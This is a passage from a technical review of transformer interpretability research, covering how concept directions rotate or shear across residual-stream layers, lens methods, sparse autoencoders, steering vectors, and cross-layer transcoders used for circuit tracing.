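| R² = 0.93 | How well the rotated concept directions match those of the next layer | One layer to the next |
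| R² = 0.76 | The same match if the directions are left as they were | One layer to the next |
| 0.38 | Share of the change in the token vectors that the best rotation explains | Layers 8–11 |
| 64% | Share of the resulting token vectors that is perpendicular to any rotation of the earlier ones | Layers 8–11 |
| 1.74 | Factor by which the token vectors grow in length | Layers 8–11 |

The first half of the table suggests that the stream rotates and the second half suggests that it doesn't, but they measure different things. The R² of 0.93 is the share of the whole arrangement of concept directions that the rotation reproduces, and leaving the directions unchanged already scores 0.76. The rotation reduces the mismatch from 24% to 7%, so it explains roughly 70% of the change. The 0.38 is already a share of the change, but it covers several layers instead of one and is measured on complete token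 vectors. These include everything the layers have just written, whereas the concept directions only show where certain concepts lie.

Both results can therefore be true. From each layer to the next, the directions that stand for concepts rotate together by a moderate angle, while most of what ends up in a token's vector is new. According to Oskin, the shared rotation stays among directions nearly perpendicular to the ones the unembedding reads, so it does not carry the answer to the output. Later layers add the answer separately. Measured with the logit lens, the answer becomes the top prediction and stays there from layer 9.2 on average, but at 39% of positions this happens only at the last layer.

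The early layers show the same pattern. Across layers 1–6, the best rotation explains 0.33 of the change, 81% of the resulting state is new, and the vectors grow by a factor of 1.59. (The two shares have different denominators, so they need not add up to one.) Averaging could hide tokens that rotate cleanly, so Oskin fitted a separate rotation for each of 44 common token types. Even for the best candidates, function words and punctuation, the rotation explained only 0.20 of the change on average. A rotation deliberately inserted between two layers as a control scored 1.00, so the method does detect a rotation when there is one.

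Oskin concludes that this network does not perform rotation, but also describes the concept directions as turning rigidly at every layer. Both can be true only if "turning" describes the net result of what a layer adds, as in the two-dimensional example.

The 29-degree rotation may be specific to small models. To turn a vector by that much, a layer has to add a vector at least sin 29° ≈ 0.48 times as long. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (NeurIPS 2025) measured these additions in Llama 3.1 70B. Their size relative to the residual stream drops sharply near the middle of the network, and later layers change the stream much less, except for the last few. Such a model is therefore unlikely to rotate the stream by 29 degrees at every layer.

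### Why adding content turns the directions

Oskin explains the turn with a linear approximation of each layer. If h is the vector that enters the layer and w is what the layer adds to it, the best linear prediction of w from h is Ah for some matrix A. The layer therefore takes the stream from h to roughly (I + A)h, where I is the identity matrix. Any invertible matrix is a stretch along perpendicular axes followed by a rotation, and the rotation in I + A is the turn of the concept directions.

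A is the sum of a symmetric part, (A + Aᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (A − Aᵀ)/2. If A is symmetric and not too large, I + A only stretches, so the rotation requires an antisymmetric part. In the two-dimensional example, the only nonzero entry in A is the 1 that copies the first coordinate to the second. The antisymmetric part of A has off-diagonal entries of −1/2 and 1/2, and the rotation in I + A is 26.6 degrees, the same angle as the fit.

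The norm of the antisymmetric part in this example is 0.707 times the norm of A, as it is for any matrix that reads one direction and writes a perpendicular one. In Oskin's models the ratio was between 0.675 and 0.687, compared with 0.7064 for a random matrix. A layer can get such a value just by reading from some directions and writing to others that are largely unrelated to them, without any special machinery for rotation.

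Oskin gives two reasons why A is so far from symmetric. First, the matrices that read from the stream and those that write to it are separate parameters, so nothing makes their product symmetric. Second, the layer is nonlinear and its input vectors are not Gaussian. If they were Gaussian, the best linear prediction would equal the layer's average matrix of derivatives. The cosine similarity between these two matrices was only 0.44 on real vectors, but rose to 0.98 on artificial Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance. Switching to the Gaussian vectors reoriented the antisymmetric part by about 65 degrees but only shrank it to 0.82 of its size, so the nonlinearity influences which way the directions turn more than how far.

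Attention contributes about the same amount to the turn at every depth, while the MLPs contribute more in deeper layers. How much more is unclear. Oskin writes that the MLPs' contribution rises from a fifth of attention's to several times attention's, but the accompanying table shows only a fourfold increase, which would leave it slightly below attention's. The two contributions don't add up to the 29 degrees because Oskin measured them on a different scale.

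A linear prediction from a token's own vector captures what attention copies from other positions only to the extent that the copied content correlates with what is already at the destination. In a second preprint, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), Oskin reports that a fixed linear map of the incoming state accounts for three quarters of what a layer adds, regardless of what the model is about to predict. Oskin thinks most of this maintains the residual stream and that only a few components determine the prediction.

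The second preprint also tests whether old content stays where a layer wrote it. Oskin made artificial writes at different depths of one of the 12-layer models and measured how much of each write's direction remained at the output. About 10% remained from a write before the second layer, because the bottom two layers erase the input token and store it in other directions. Up to 80% remained from a write in the last third. Between those depths, the stream carries a write in its original coordinates, and a signal along a randomly chosen direction could pass from one installed component to another in a later layer.

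That is closer to a shear than a rotation, at least in the middle of the network. If the layers rotated everything, a later component would have to read along a different direction from the one an earlier component wrote. But concepts that the model uses could be less stable than a random direction, which the model's own components are unlikely to read or cancel.

### Angles that arise by chance

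In *An Analysis of Residual-Stream Geometry Across Transformer Depth*, Bhattacharya and Kolli (2026) also fitted a Procrustes rotation to each pair of neighbouring layers, using six instruction-tuned models that generated code or translated between languages. The vectors moved further in the early and late layers than in the middle third. The rotation was nearly the same size at every depth, but the part of the change that no rotation could explain peaked at the last transition between layers. This agrees with Oskin's finding that the final layers mostly write new content.

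The constant rotation size may not mean much. A common measure of it is the distance of R from the identity, and for any orthogonal matrix

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R),

where d is the number of dimensions. The trace of a random rotation is close to zero compared with d, so nearly all random rotations lie at almost the same distance from the identity, √(2d). A fit that mostly reflects noise would give about this value at every layer. As Oskin relates, Bhattacharya and Kolli themselves warn that their rotation sizes may be at this chance level. They present their results as descriptions of geometry and make no causal claims.

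A turn of 29 degrees in 768 dimensions gives a distance of √(2 × 768 × (1 − cos 29°)), or about 13.9, whereas two unrelated orthogonal matrices would be about 39 apart. Oskin's roughly 250,000 token vectors are also far more than the fit needs. The turn is real by this test, but the test can't distinguish a rotation from a shear.

### "Rotation-dominated" layers in larger models

A layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input, describes what the layer does to a small change in the residual stream. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the exact Jacobian of every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 text samples. They report that rotation dominates the Jacobians of early layers, while those of late layers are nearly symmetric, and call the first five layers of Llama "near-pure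 rotators".

The first five layers of Llama are not rotations in the mathematical sense. The condition number of a matrix is its largest stretching factor divided by its smallest. It is 1 for a rotation, which stretches nothing, but about a million in these layers.

One of Fernando and Guitchounts's two main reasons for describing the change as rotation is that about 98% of the eigenvalues are complex, which points to rotation within planes. But about 99% of the eigenvalues of a random matrix of the same width, 4,096, would also be complex, so the 98% figure reveals little about the effect of training.

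Their other measure, self-alignment, compares the 64 input directions that a layer amplifies most with the 64 output directions in which the amplified content comes out. The value is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and about 0.016 if they are unrelated. Llama's early layers score about 0.04. Fernando and Guitchounts give 0.016 as the value for a pure rotator in the main text, but in their methods section they give it as the value for random subspaces and assign 1 to all normal matrices, which include rotations. The measure isn't well defined for a rotation, because a rotation scales all directions equally and so amplifies none the most.

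Another of their statistics, the Henrici departure, measures how far a matrix is from being normal, and is zero for a rotation. In Llama it falls from 0.91 in the early layers to 0.47 in the late ones. The early layers therefore strongly amplify a few directions and write the result along unrelated ones, which is much closer to the head that reads e₁ and writes e₃ than to a rotation.

Fernando and Guitchounts, though, gave each layer a single token as its context. Every head could attend only to that token, so the effect here does not come from attention moving information between positions. Their Jacobians describe how a layer re-encodes a position's own content. These Jacobians also differ from Oskin's matrix A, which is a best linear prediction and had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 with the average Jacobian in Oskin's models.

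The late layers' Jacobians are nearly symmetric mostly because the skip connection adds an identity matrix to every Jacobian. After Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted this matrix, self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 at every depth of Llama. The attention and MLP layers' contribution is therefore far from symmetric at every depth, but in the late layers it is smaller relative to the skip connection's.

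Training causes much of this. In OLMo, it lowered self-alignment from 0.95 to 0.65 in the middle layers and from 0.98 to 0.86 in the late layers. Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the Jacobians of all layers together to see how a small change at the first layer affects the last. In Llama, a chain of rotations would preserve all 4,096 dimensions, but the product had an effective rank of 6.7, meaning that its strength was concentrated in about seven directions. OLMo's effective rank was about 326 before training and 42 after. Effective rank weights each direction by its squared gain, so signals in the other directions may still get through weakly, and they can matter if a later head reads exactly those directions.

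The narrowing depends largely on the mismatch between input and output directions. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the non-normal part of each Jacobian but kept its eigenvalues, the effective rank in Llama rose from 7.1 to 45.4.

### Why attention writes away from the output

If layers add the answer late instead of turning earlier content into it, the content that attention moves before then must lie in other directions. Oskin passed each attention and MLP output through the final normalization and the unembedding, then measured the angle between the resulting logits and the model's final logits. For attention, the angle was between 75 and 96 degrees at every layer. For the MLPs, it was near 85 degrees through most of the network and fell to about 55 degrees at the end.

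Such angles could be an accident, since unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. To test whether the angles matter, Oskin turned every head's value vectors in each of the five trained models by 10 degrees toward the directions that the unembedding reads, then let attention average them as usual. This raised the loss 64 times as much as a random turn of the same size, with a range of 38 to 82 across models. The ratio was 84 at 20 degrees but fell to 16 at 40 degrees, because a turn that large does a lot of damage in any direction.

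In a control experiment, each position kept its own turned value vector instead of receiving an average over other positions, and the ratios at 10 and 20 degrees dropped to 1.05 and 1.14. Turning the values toward the output is therefore harmful only when attention mixes them across positions. Oskin calls the separation "insulation" because if the value vectors contained predictions, averaging them would blur the predictions of different positions together.

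The experiment is good evidence for the claim about mixing, but it perturbs models whose weights were trained with the values elsewhere, so it doesn't show that a model must be arranged this way. Oskin also trained 15 models with a penalty that pushed every layer's vectors toward the final prediction, and six became usable. Their average perplexity was 19.5, close to the 19.2 of the ordinary models. Unusually, their MLPs added 9,103 to the answer's logit while attention subtracted 8,113. Their early layers also used about 14 effective dimensions instead of 25. So a model can work without the separation, at least on the benchmarks used, though the near-cancellation suggests that attention then has to undo the blurring.

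Insulation doesn't directly explain where the MLPs write either. MLPs don't mix information between positions, yet over layers 1–7 their outputs are on average about as far from the output directions as attention's (84.5 against 84.9 degrees). Oskin suggests they write there because the content they read and build on is already there, which is plausible but untested.

On general text, the last few MLP layers of the ordinary models write almost all of the final answer's logit, about a third of it in the very last layer, and attention contributes almost nothing. On particular tasks, some heads write directly to the output, such as the name movers in GPT-2 small.

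Larger models have a similar geometry. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) examined 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. In all of them, the unembedding direction of the predicted token was nearly perpendicular to the directions along which the stream varied most between prompts. On prompts that called for a one-token answer, the part of the stream closest to the prediction had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, regardless of the model's width. These results are consistent with Oskin's view that most computation takes place away from the output, but the study didn't test whether mixing is the reason.

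### Rotations between separately trained models

The clearest cases of one rotation relating two whole streams come from comparing different models at the same depth. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine versions of Pythia-70m, a six-layer model with a 512-dimensional stream, trained from different random seeds. At every internal layer from the second block on, a sparse autoencoder trained on one version reconstructed the other versions' vectors less accurately than predicting the average vector would. After a Procrustes rotation aligned the two models' vectors, the same autoencoder explained 85 to 99% of the variance.

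The fitted rotations were about as far from the identity as random ones, with an average distance of 31.99 compared with √(2 × 512) = 32. McCann also compared their eigenvalues with those of uniformly random rotations and found no difference. Oskin found much the same after aligning two of the GPT-2-size models by their output directions. The models' concept directions were 89.7 degrees apart on average, about what chance would give.

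The choice of coordinates in the residual stream is arbitrary, so we would expect each training run to settle on its own. But McCann's stronger claim, that the models share the same features up to a random rotation, needs more support. In the blog post *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann reports that with random Gaussian vectors of the right mean and covariance, the autoencoder explains 94 to 98% of the variance. A good score after rotation may therefore show only that the rotation lined up the main axes of variation. McCann also found that the directions different models' autoencoders use to write their features matched closely without any rotation, with an average best cosine above 0.9, even though a random rotation between the models should have misaligned them.

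A test that matches individual vectors avoids the first problem. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted rotations between language models each trained on a single language. After rotation, the nearest vector in the other model was the correct counterpart in 98.1% of cases for English and French at layer 8, and 98.7% for English and Russian at layer 6. Rotation made retrieval far more accurate at every layer, and a more flexible map did not improve it further.

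The coordinates may also drift during training. McCann compared layer 3 of a Pythia model at an early checkpoint with the same layer at the end of training. An autoencoder from one checkpoint failed on the other, but a rotation raised the explained variance from −0.86 to 0.73. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81, about half that of a random rotation. McCann cautions that this is a single comparison.

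No layer performs any of these rotations. Two trained models can hold much the same content at a given depth and differ mainly in their coordinates, so a rotation between them fits well.

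## Following one concept's direction from layer to layer

A rotation fitted to the whole residual stream describes how thousands of features change direction on average. Detecting or suppressing a single concept, such as sarcasm, requires knowing that concept's own direction at each layer.

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) followed 17 concepts, including sarcasm, negation, urgency and deception, through 29 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, for a total of 493 concept-model pairs. Henry posted the preprint in May 2026 and withdrew several claims about what the measurements imply in an August revision.

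### A direction from two averages

For each concept, Henry used about 250 pairs of paragraphs written by language models. Both paragraphs in a pair have the same topic, but only one expresses the concept. (Human raters found that for three of the concepts, many of the second paragraphs expressed the opposite instead.) Henry recorded the residual vector at the last token of every paragraph and averaged the two groups separately. If m₊(ℓ) and m₋(ℓ) are the averages at layer ℓ, the concept's direction there is

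u(ℓ) = (m₊(ℓ) − m₋(ℓ)) / ‖m₊(ℓ) − m₋(ℓ)‖.

Subtracting one group's average from the other's removes most of what the two groups have in common. Because the vectors come from the last token, the only information they contain from the rest of the paragraph is what attention has moved there.

To find the layers in which a concept forms, Henry computed how far apart the groups are relative to their spread:

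S(ℓ) = ‖m₊(ℓ) − m₋(ℓ)‖ / √(½(tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)).

Here Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the two groups, and their traces give the total variance within each group. The curve S rises and falls with depth, often with several peaks. A companion paper, *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026), defines a zone as the stretch of layers around one peak, bounded by the low points on either side. A concept had 2.21 zones per model on average.

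The entry-exit cosine, |u(start) · u(end)|, compares the direction at a zone's first layer with the direction at its last. It is 1 if the two lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. Because Henry takes the absolute value, a complete reversal counts as no change.

The mean cosine over all 493 pairs was 0.285, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. In 15.4% of pairs the cosine was below 0.1, so the two directions were nearly perpendicular. GPT-2 small had the lowest average of any model (0.103) and Qwen2.5-3B the highest (0.489).

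The zones together cover every layer of the model. In 113 of the 493 pairs, a single zone spanned all the layers, so the cosine compared the first layer with the last. The mean therefore mixes changes over a few layers with changes over the whole depth.

### Noise, width and added content

An average of 250 pairs is an estimate, and two noisy estimates of the same direction will disagree. To measure this disagreement, Henry split the pairs in half and computed the direction from each half at the same layer. In seven models the two directions had a mean cosine of 0.970, far above 0.285. In an eighth, Gemma 2 2B, it was only 0.760.

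The expected agreement follows a simple formula. If each half contains n pairs, the cosine is roughly

1 / (1 + c/n),

where c is the variance of the differences within pairs, divided by the squared length of the true difference between the averages. Henry reports fitted values of about 3.3 for GPT-2 and 49 for Gemma 2 2B. With 125 pairs in each half, these give cosines of 0.97 and 0.72, close to the measured values.

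Henry checked the noise at the peak of S, where the estimate of the direction is best, but the entry-exit cosine uses the first layer of a zone, where the estimate is worse. By the formula, noise alone could reduce a typical cosine from 1 to 0.285 only if the directions estimated from two halves of the data had a cosine below 0.1 at the entry layer. That could happen at a model's first layer, where only one attention layer has carried information from the rest of the paragraph to the last token, but it is unlikely to explain the average, as Henry also argues.

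The width of the zones is a bigger problem. Wider zones had lower cosines (a correlation of −0.53) because the direction has more layers in which to change. Cutting the same curves into narrower zones would therefore show less change in the same models. Henry used default settings for the cuts and did not test others. The largest change in a single layer hardly depends on zone width, and it averaged 0.380 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means perpendicular. Oskin's 29-degree turn per layer would be about 0.13 on that scale.

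Henry calls the change a rotation, but added content can produce it too, as in the earlier sum of 2e₁ and 2e₃. If the difference between the averages is d at a zone's entry and the layers add a perpendicular difference a, the difference at the exit is d + a, and

cos = ‖d‖ / √(‖d‖² + ‖a‖²).

This equals 0.285 if a is 3.4 times as long as d, and 0.1 if a is ten times as long. Such growth is possible because the stream's vectors get longer with depth. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) confirmed this for several families of models in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*.

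A true rotation would instead shrink the component along d to 0.285 times its former size, but Henry's cosines can't show such shrinkage because Henry first scales every direction to length one. Henry cautions that each layer's direction is estimated separately and that "rotation" here means a difference between two estimates, so nobody has observed a movement.

### Translating each layer into the last one

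Whatever causes the change, there are several ways to keep track of a concept while its direction changes. The oldest of the ones considered here is the tuned lens of 2023, which learns a separate translation from each layer to the last. As Lawson and colleagues write it, the translator for layer ℓ turns a vector x into

x′ = x + W_ℓ x + b_ℓ,

where training sets the matrix W_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ. The model's own unembedding then turns x′ into a prediction, and training makes that prediction as close as possible to the one the model finally gives. The formula adds the correction to x itself, so weight decay pulls the translator toward leaving x unchanged.

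The translator at layer ℓ maps a direction v to (I + W_ℓ)v in the last layer's coordinates. If a concept lies along v at one layer and along v′ at another, the two layers' translators may map both to the same direction. Because W_ℓ can be any matrix, they can do this whether the change between layers is a rotation, a shear or a stretch.

The training goal causes a different error. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out "spider" before it can answer "8". A translator can predict the final answer well by mapping the middle layer's state straight to "8", even if that state represents only "spider" so far. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead in this way on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, and that it is less useful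 than the plain logit lens for following such a step through the layers.

### Matching features, or sharing a dictionary

A second approach follows features from sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder's decoder gives each feature a vector, which is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. With a separate autoencoder for each layer, feature 500 at layer 6 has no relation to feature 500 at layer 7. Balagansky et al. and Laptev et al. (2025) match features by the similarity of their decoder vectors. In the simplest version, the partner of feature i is the feature j at the next layer with the largest value of

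(d_i · d_j) / (‖d_i‖ ‖d_j‖),

where d_i and d_j are the two decoder vectors. Repeating this at every layer produces a chain of features, which can reveal how a concept's direction changes without anyone having to name the concept in advance.

A chain of feature matches can go wrong even if each match looks reasonable. Suppose each layer adds new content that is perpendicular to the feature's current vector and equally long. Neighbouring vectors then have a cosine of 0.71, far above chance in a stream with hundreds of dimensions, but after three layers the cosine with the original vector is only 0.35. Vector similarity doesn't show whether the last feature still represents the same concept, so checking this requires looking at which texts activate the feature or what it causes.

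Comparing decoder vectors works better for following content that stays at one position than for following content that an attention head re-encodes. The head in the four-dimensional example reads "Digital" along e₁ and writes "say D" along e₃. These vectors have a cosine of zero, so the comparison would show no link between them, even though the head connects them directly.

#### One dictionary for every layer

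Lawson and colleagues avoided the matching step by training a single autoencoder on the vectors from all layers. It turns a vector x into a list of feature strengths h and then into a reconstruction x̂:

h = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x − b)), and x̂ = W_dec h + b.

TopK keeps the k largest values, usually 32 in the researchers' experiments, and sets the rest to zero. The same matrices apply to every layer, so a feature has one fixed direction throughout the network. They trained such dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as well as on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

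They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on at later ones, because the residual stream preserves what each layer writes. To test this, they calculated how a feature's activity at a token is distributed over the layers. If h_j(x_{t,ℓ}) is the strength of feature j at token t and layer ℓ, the share of layer ℓ is

P(ℓ | t, j) = h_j(x_{t,ℓ}) / Σ h_j(x_{t,ℓ′}), summed over all layers ℓ′.

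The variance of this distribution is zero if the feature is active at only one layer. If a feature is active at layer 3 for one token and at layer 9 for another, the variance is zero for each token alone but 9 for the two tokens weighted equally.

The results were similar to this example. Over 10 million tokens, the variance for a typical feature was 54 to 88% of the variance for all features combined, which means most features appeared at many layers. But the variance for a single token was only about 1 to 10% of the feature's total, so for any given token, a feature was usually active at one layer or a few.

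The method could produce this result even if old content stays in the stream, because Lawson and colleagues scale every vector to the same variance before encoding it. If later layers add a lot of new content, the old content makes up a smaller part of the scaled vector, and its features may no longer be among the 32 strongest. So when a feature switches off, the model may have removed the concept, re-encoded it along another direction, or added stronger content.

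Lawson and colleagues also tried applying the tuned-lens translators before the shared autoencoder. If different coordinates at each layer were the main problem, features should then have remained active across more layers. Features did so to some extent for single tokens, but over many tokens the variance for a typical feature fell to between 37 and 41% of the total. The researchers found no clear overall increase in the number of layers where features were active, and concluded that drift in the representations remains a significant obstacle. Cross-layer transcoders instead let one feature write along a separate direction at each later layer.

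### Following a direction to the words it can produce

Gurnee and colleagues used derivatives instead. They asked how a small change to the residual vector at one layer would alter the final vectors at the same position and at all later ones. The answer for a single prompt depends on what the model happens to be doing, so they averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over prompts and positions with t′ ≥ t.

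The result is one matrix per layer. Multiplying a vector by J_ℓ gives its average effect on the final vectors, and the unembedding W_U turns this effect into scores for words. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)).

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the direction at layer ℓ for one word in the vocabulary. The word "spider" therefore has a different vector at each layer. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity, so "spider" has the same vector at every layer.

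This method can follow a concept through attention, which a comparison of decoder vectors cannot do. In the four-dimensional example, if the attention weight stays fixed, a push of size 1 along e₁ at the source raises the logit of "D" at the destination by 0.8. The derivative of that logit at the source is therefore 0.8e₁, even though the unembedding reads "D" along e₃. A push along e₃ would also raise the logit of "D" at its own position, through the skip connection. The average in J_ℓ mixes both effects, so the vector for "D" before the head acts would have components along both e₁ and e₃.

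#### Swapping one word for another

Finding "spider" in a middle layer doesn't show that the model uses it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the strengths of two words and left everything else alone. If V is the matrix with the two words' vectors as columns and V† is its pseudoinverse, the strengths are c = V†h, and the edited vector is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ swaps the two numbers in c. After they swapped "spider" and "ant" in the prompt about web-spinning animals, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6".

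On 50 prompts with one unspoken step, such as "spider" on the way to the answer "8", swapping the vector for the intermediate word made the matching answer rank first 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answers did, which suggests that the model was using "spider" before it had computed "8", rather than that the vector for "spider" already contained some of the answer.

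The lens also showed intermediate results in the right order. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, and 49 only in the last layers.

#### What the word directions leave out

Jacobian lens vectors are a small part of how a model represents a concept. Gurnee and colleagues also built concept vectors from averages, using a method similar to Henry's, and approximated each one as a sum of at most 16 lens vectors. The sum accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance. Most of a concept's average direction could therefore change between layers while the part that leads to words stays the same, or the reverse.

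The small part had a disproportionate effect, though. In a separate test with 90 two-step prompts, the researchers split a vector for the unspoken concept into a part made of lens vectors and a remainder. Swapping the lens part, which held 10 to 15% of the variance, changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented that swap from changing the lens part at later layers.

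Other computations use parts of the concept's representation outside the lens vector. When the model was given a Spanish passage, swapping the lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" made it name Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model must also represent the language in some other way, which following only the lens vector would miss.

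A more basic limit is that the method assigns vectors only to single-token words. It is also least informative in roughly the first third of the network, where the lists of words are mostly noise. Because it is a linear approximation averaged over many contexts, it can miss effects that occur only in particular contexts. Any lens based on the vocabulary also has trouble with concepts that have no obvious word. Henry gives this as the reason for using contrasting texts, with credibility as one example.

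### Using a direction at the wrong layer

These changes matter for probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept along some direction, and for steering a model by adding a concept vector. Suppose someone fits a vector at one layer and applies it at another, where the concept's direction has a cosine of 0.285 with the original. A steering vector of length 1 then contributes only 0.285 along the concept's current direction, and about 92% of its squared length lies in other directions. Removing the original direction to erase the concept would leave 96% of the distance between the two group averages.

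A much smaller mismatch can matter too. Henry compared the direction at a zone's last layer with the direction at the next layer, across 598 boundaries between zones, and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.828. Removing a direction that has this similarity to the correct one would still leave 56% of the distance between the averages.

These figures assume that the model uses the concept along its average direction. If a later head still reads the direction from an earlier layer, steering along that direction could work better than one would expect from the cosine similarity. An intervention is therefore a better way than measuring the angle to test whether the model still uses the earlier direction.

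In Henry's own interventions, removing a concept's direction just after a zone, or at the last layer if the zone ended there, reduced the separation between the groups at the model's final layer by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. (This excludes 21 pairs, nearly all from two GPT-2 models, in which the removal did not reduce the separation.) In 69.2% of the 493 pairs, removing the directions found at the ends of the zones reduced the separation more than removing those found at the peaks.

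There is no good evidence for a special layer at which a concept's direction is final. The May version attributed the advantage of the end of a zone to the direction having settled by then, but the August version withdraws that claim. Such an advantage could also arise because later layers are closer to the point of measurement, which leaves the model less chance to rebuild the concept. When Henry compared the ends of zones with other layers at a similar depth, the ends did better in only 53.3% of pairs, about what chance would give.

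Henry also mentions a steering pilot for sentiment in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A single direction was the stronger intervention at one point in the early and middle layers. In the deep layers it had almost no effect, while using a separate direction for each layer had the strongest effect. Henry treats the result as an open question because the pilot covered one concept in one model and nobody confirmed that the text stayed coherent at the strongest setting.

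## Completing an acronym: circuit tracing with attention held fixed

A steering vector tests one concept that a researcher has already chosen. Circuit tracing starts from a model's answer to a single prompt and works backwards to the features that produced it, including those that attention heads copied from earlier words. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) illustrate the method by tracing how a model completes an acronym.

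Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", an 18-layer research model continued with "DAG". The group is fictional, so the model probably had to build the acronym from the words. Its tokenizer marks capitals with a separate caps-lock token, so the prompt ends in the token "n" and the answer is the single token "dag". The model therefore has to produce all three letters in one step, at a position that holds none of the three words.

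### Why transcoders replace the MLPs

Sparse autoencoders describe what a vector contains, but not how the model computed it. Suppose one autoencoder feature is active before an MLP and another after it. Any influence the first has on the second runs through thousands of nonlinear neurons and depends on everything else in the vector. Researchers can measure that influence on one text, but the result may not hold for another.

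Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) illustrate the problem in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* with a feature for Polish surnames. Measuring how much this feature helps activate a later feature on one text doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

A transcoder imitates the MLP itself. It takes the MLP's input x and computes

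z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), and output = W_dec z + b_dec,

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training brings the output close to the real MLP's output, and a penalty on the feature strengths z keeps most of them at zero. Each feature has an encoder vector e, the direction it reads, and a decoder vector d, the direction it writes. If feature i writes at one layer and feature j reads at a later layer and the same position, i contributes

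z_i (d_i · e_j)

to the input of j. Only z_i depends on the text. The dot product is fixed once training ends, so researchers can also study it without any prompt.

Dunefsky and colleagues extended the formula to attention. The contribution of position s, through one head, to feature j at position t is

A(t,s) · (e_j · W_O W_V x_s).

This is the head's output for one source position, measured along the direction that feature j reads.

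Transcoder features seem to be about as interpretable as autoencoder features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features, a difference too small to favour either. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that skip transcoders, which add a linear path from the MLP's input to its output, offer a better trade-off between interpretability and model performance than autoencoders do.

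### One feature with many decoders

An ordinary transcoder has separate features for each layer, which produces long chains of near-duplicates when a model repeatedly strengthens the same concept. This strengthening is often useful because, where the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, as in the 18-layer model, normalization shrinks content from earlier layers unless later layers amplify it.

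Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to combine such chains. Each feature reads the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, the feature strengths and the reconstructed MLP output are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ), and ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec,k→ℓ a_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ.

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimizes

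Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c ‖D_i‖ a_i),

where y_ℓ is the real MLP output and D_i is the list of all of feature i's decoder vectors, joined end to end. The constants λ and c set the strength and shape of the penalty. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very strong feature costs hardly more than a moderately strong one, so the penalty mainly limits how many features are active.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, an average of 88 active features per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 11.5%. A CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, had 30 million features, 235 active features per token, and an error of 21.7%.

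### A replacement for the whole model

Replacing every MLP with the CLT's reconstruction gives a replacement model. It computes attention and normalization as usual, but errors in earlier reconstructions alter each layer's input. With the largest CLT, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. The test left out easy tokens by using only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

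A replacement that disagrees with the model half the time can't explain every answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention weights and normalization denominators.
2. At each layer and position, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction, as a constant error term.
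3. They hold the attention weights and the denominators at their recorded values.

On that prompt, the local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly. The error terms would guarantee this match even if the dictionary were useless, so it is not evidence for the features.

The benefit is that everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input becomes multiplication by fixed matrices. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. Elhage and colleagues froze attention for the same reason in models without MLPs. The drawback in both cases is that the analysis can't explain why a head attended where it did.

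### What an edge adds up

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features at each position, the token embeddings, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s Σ e_tᵀ P_ℓ d_s,ℓ, summed over layers ℓ from the source's layer up to the one before the target's.

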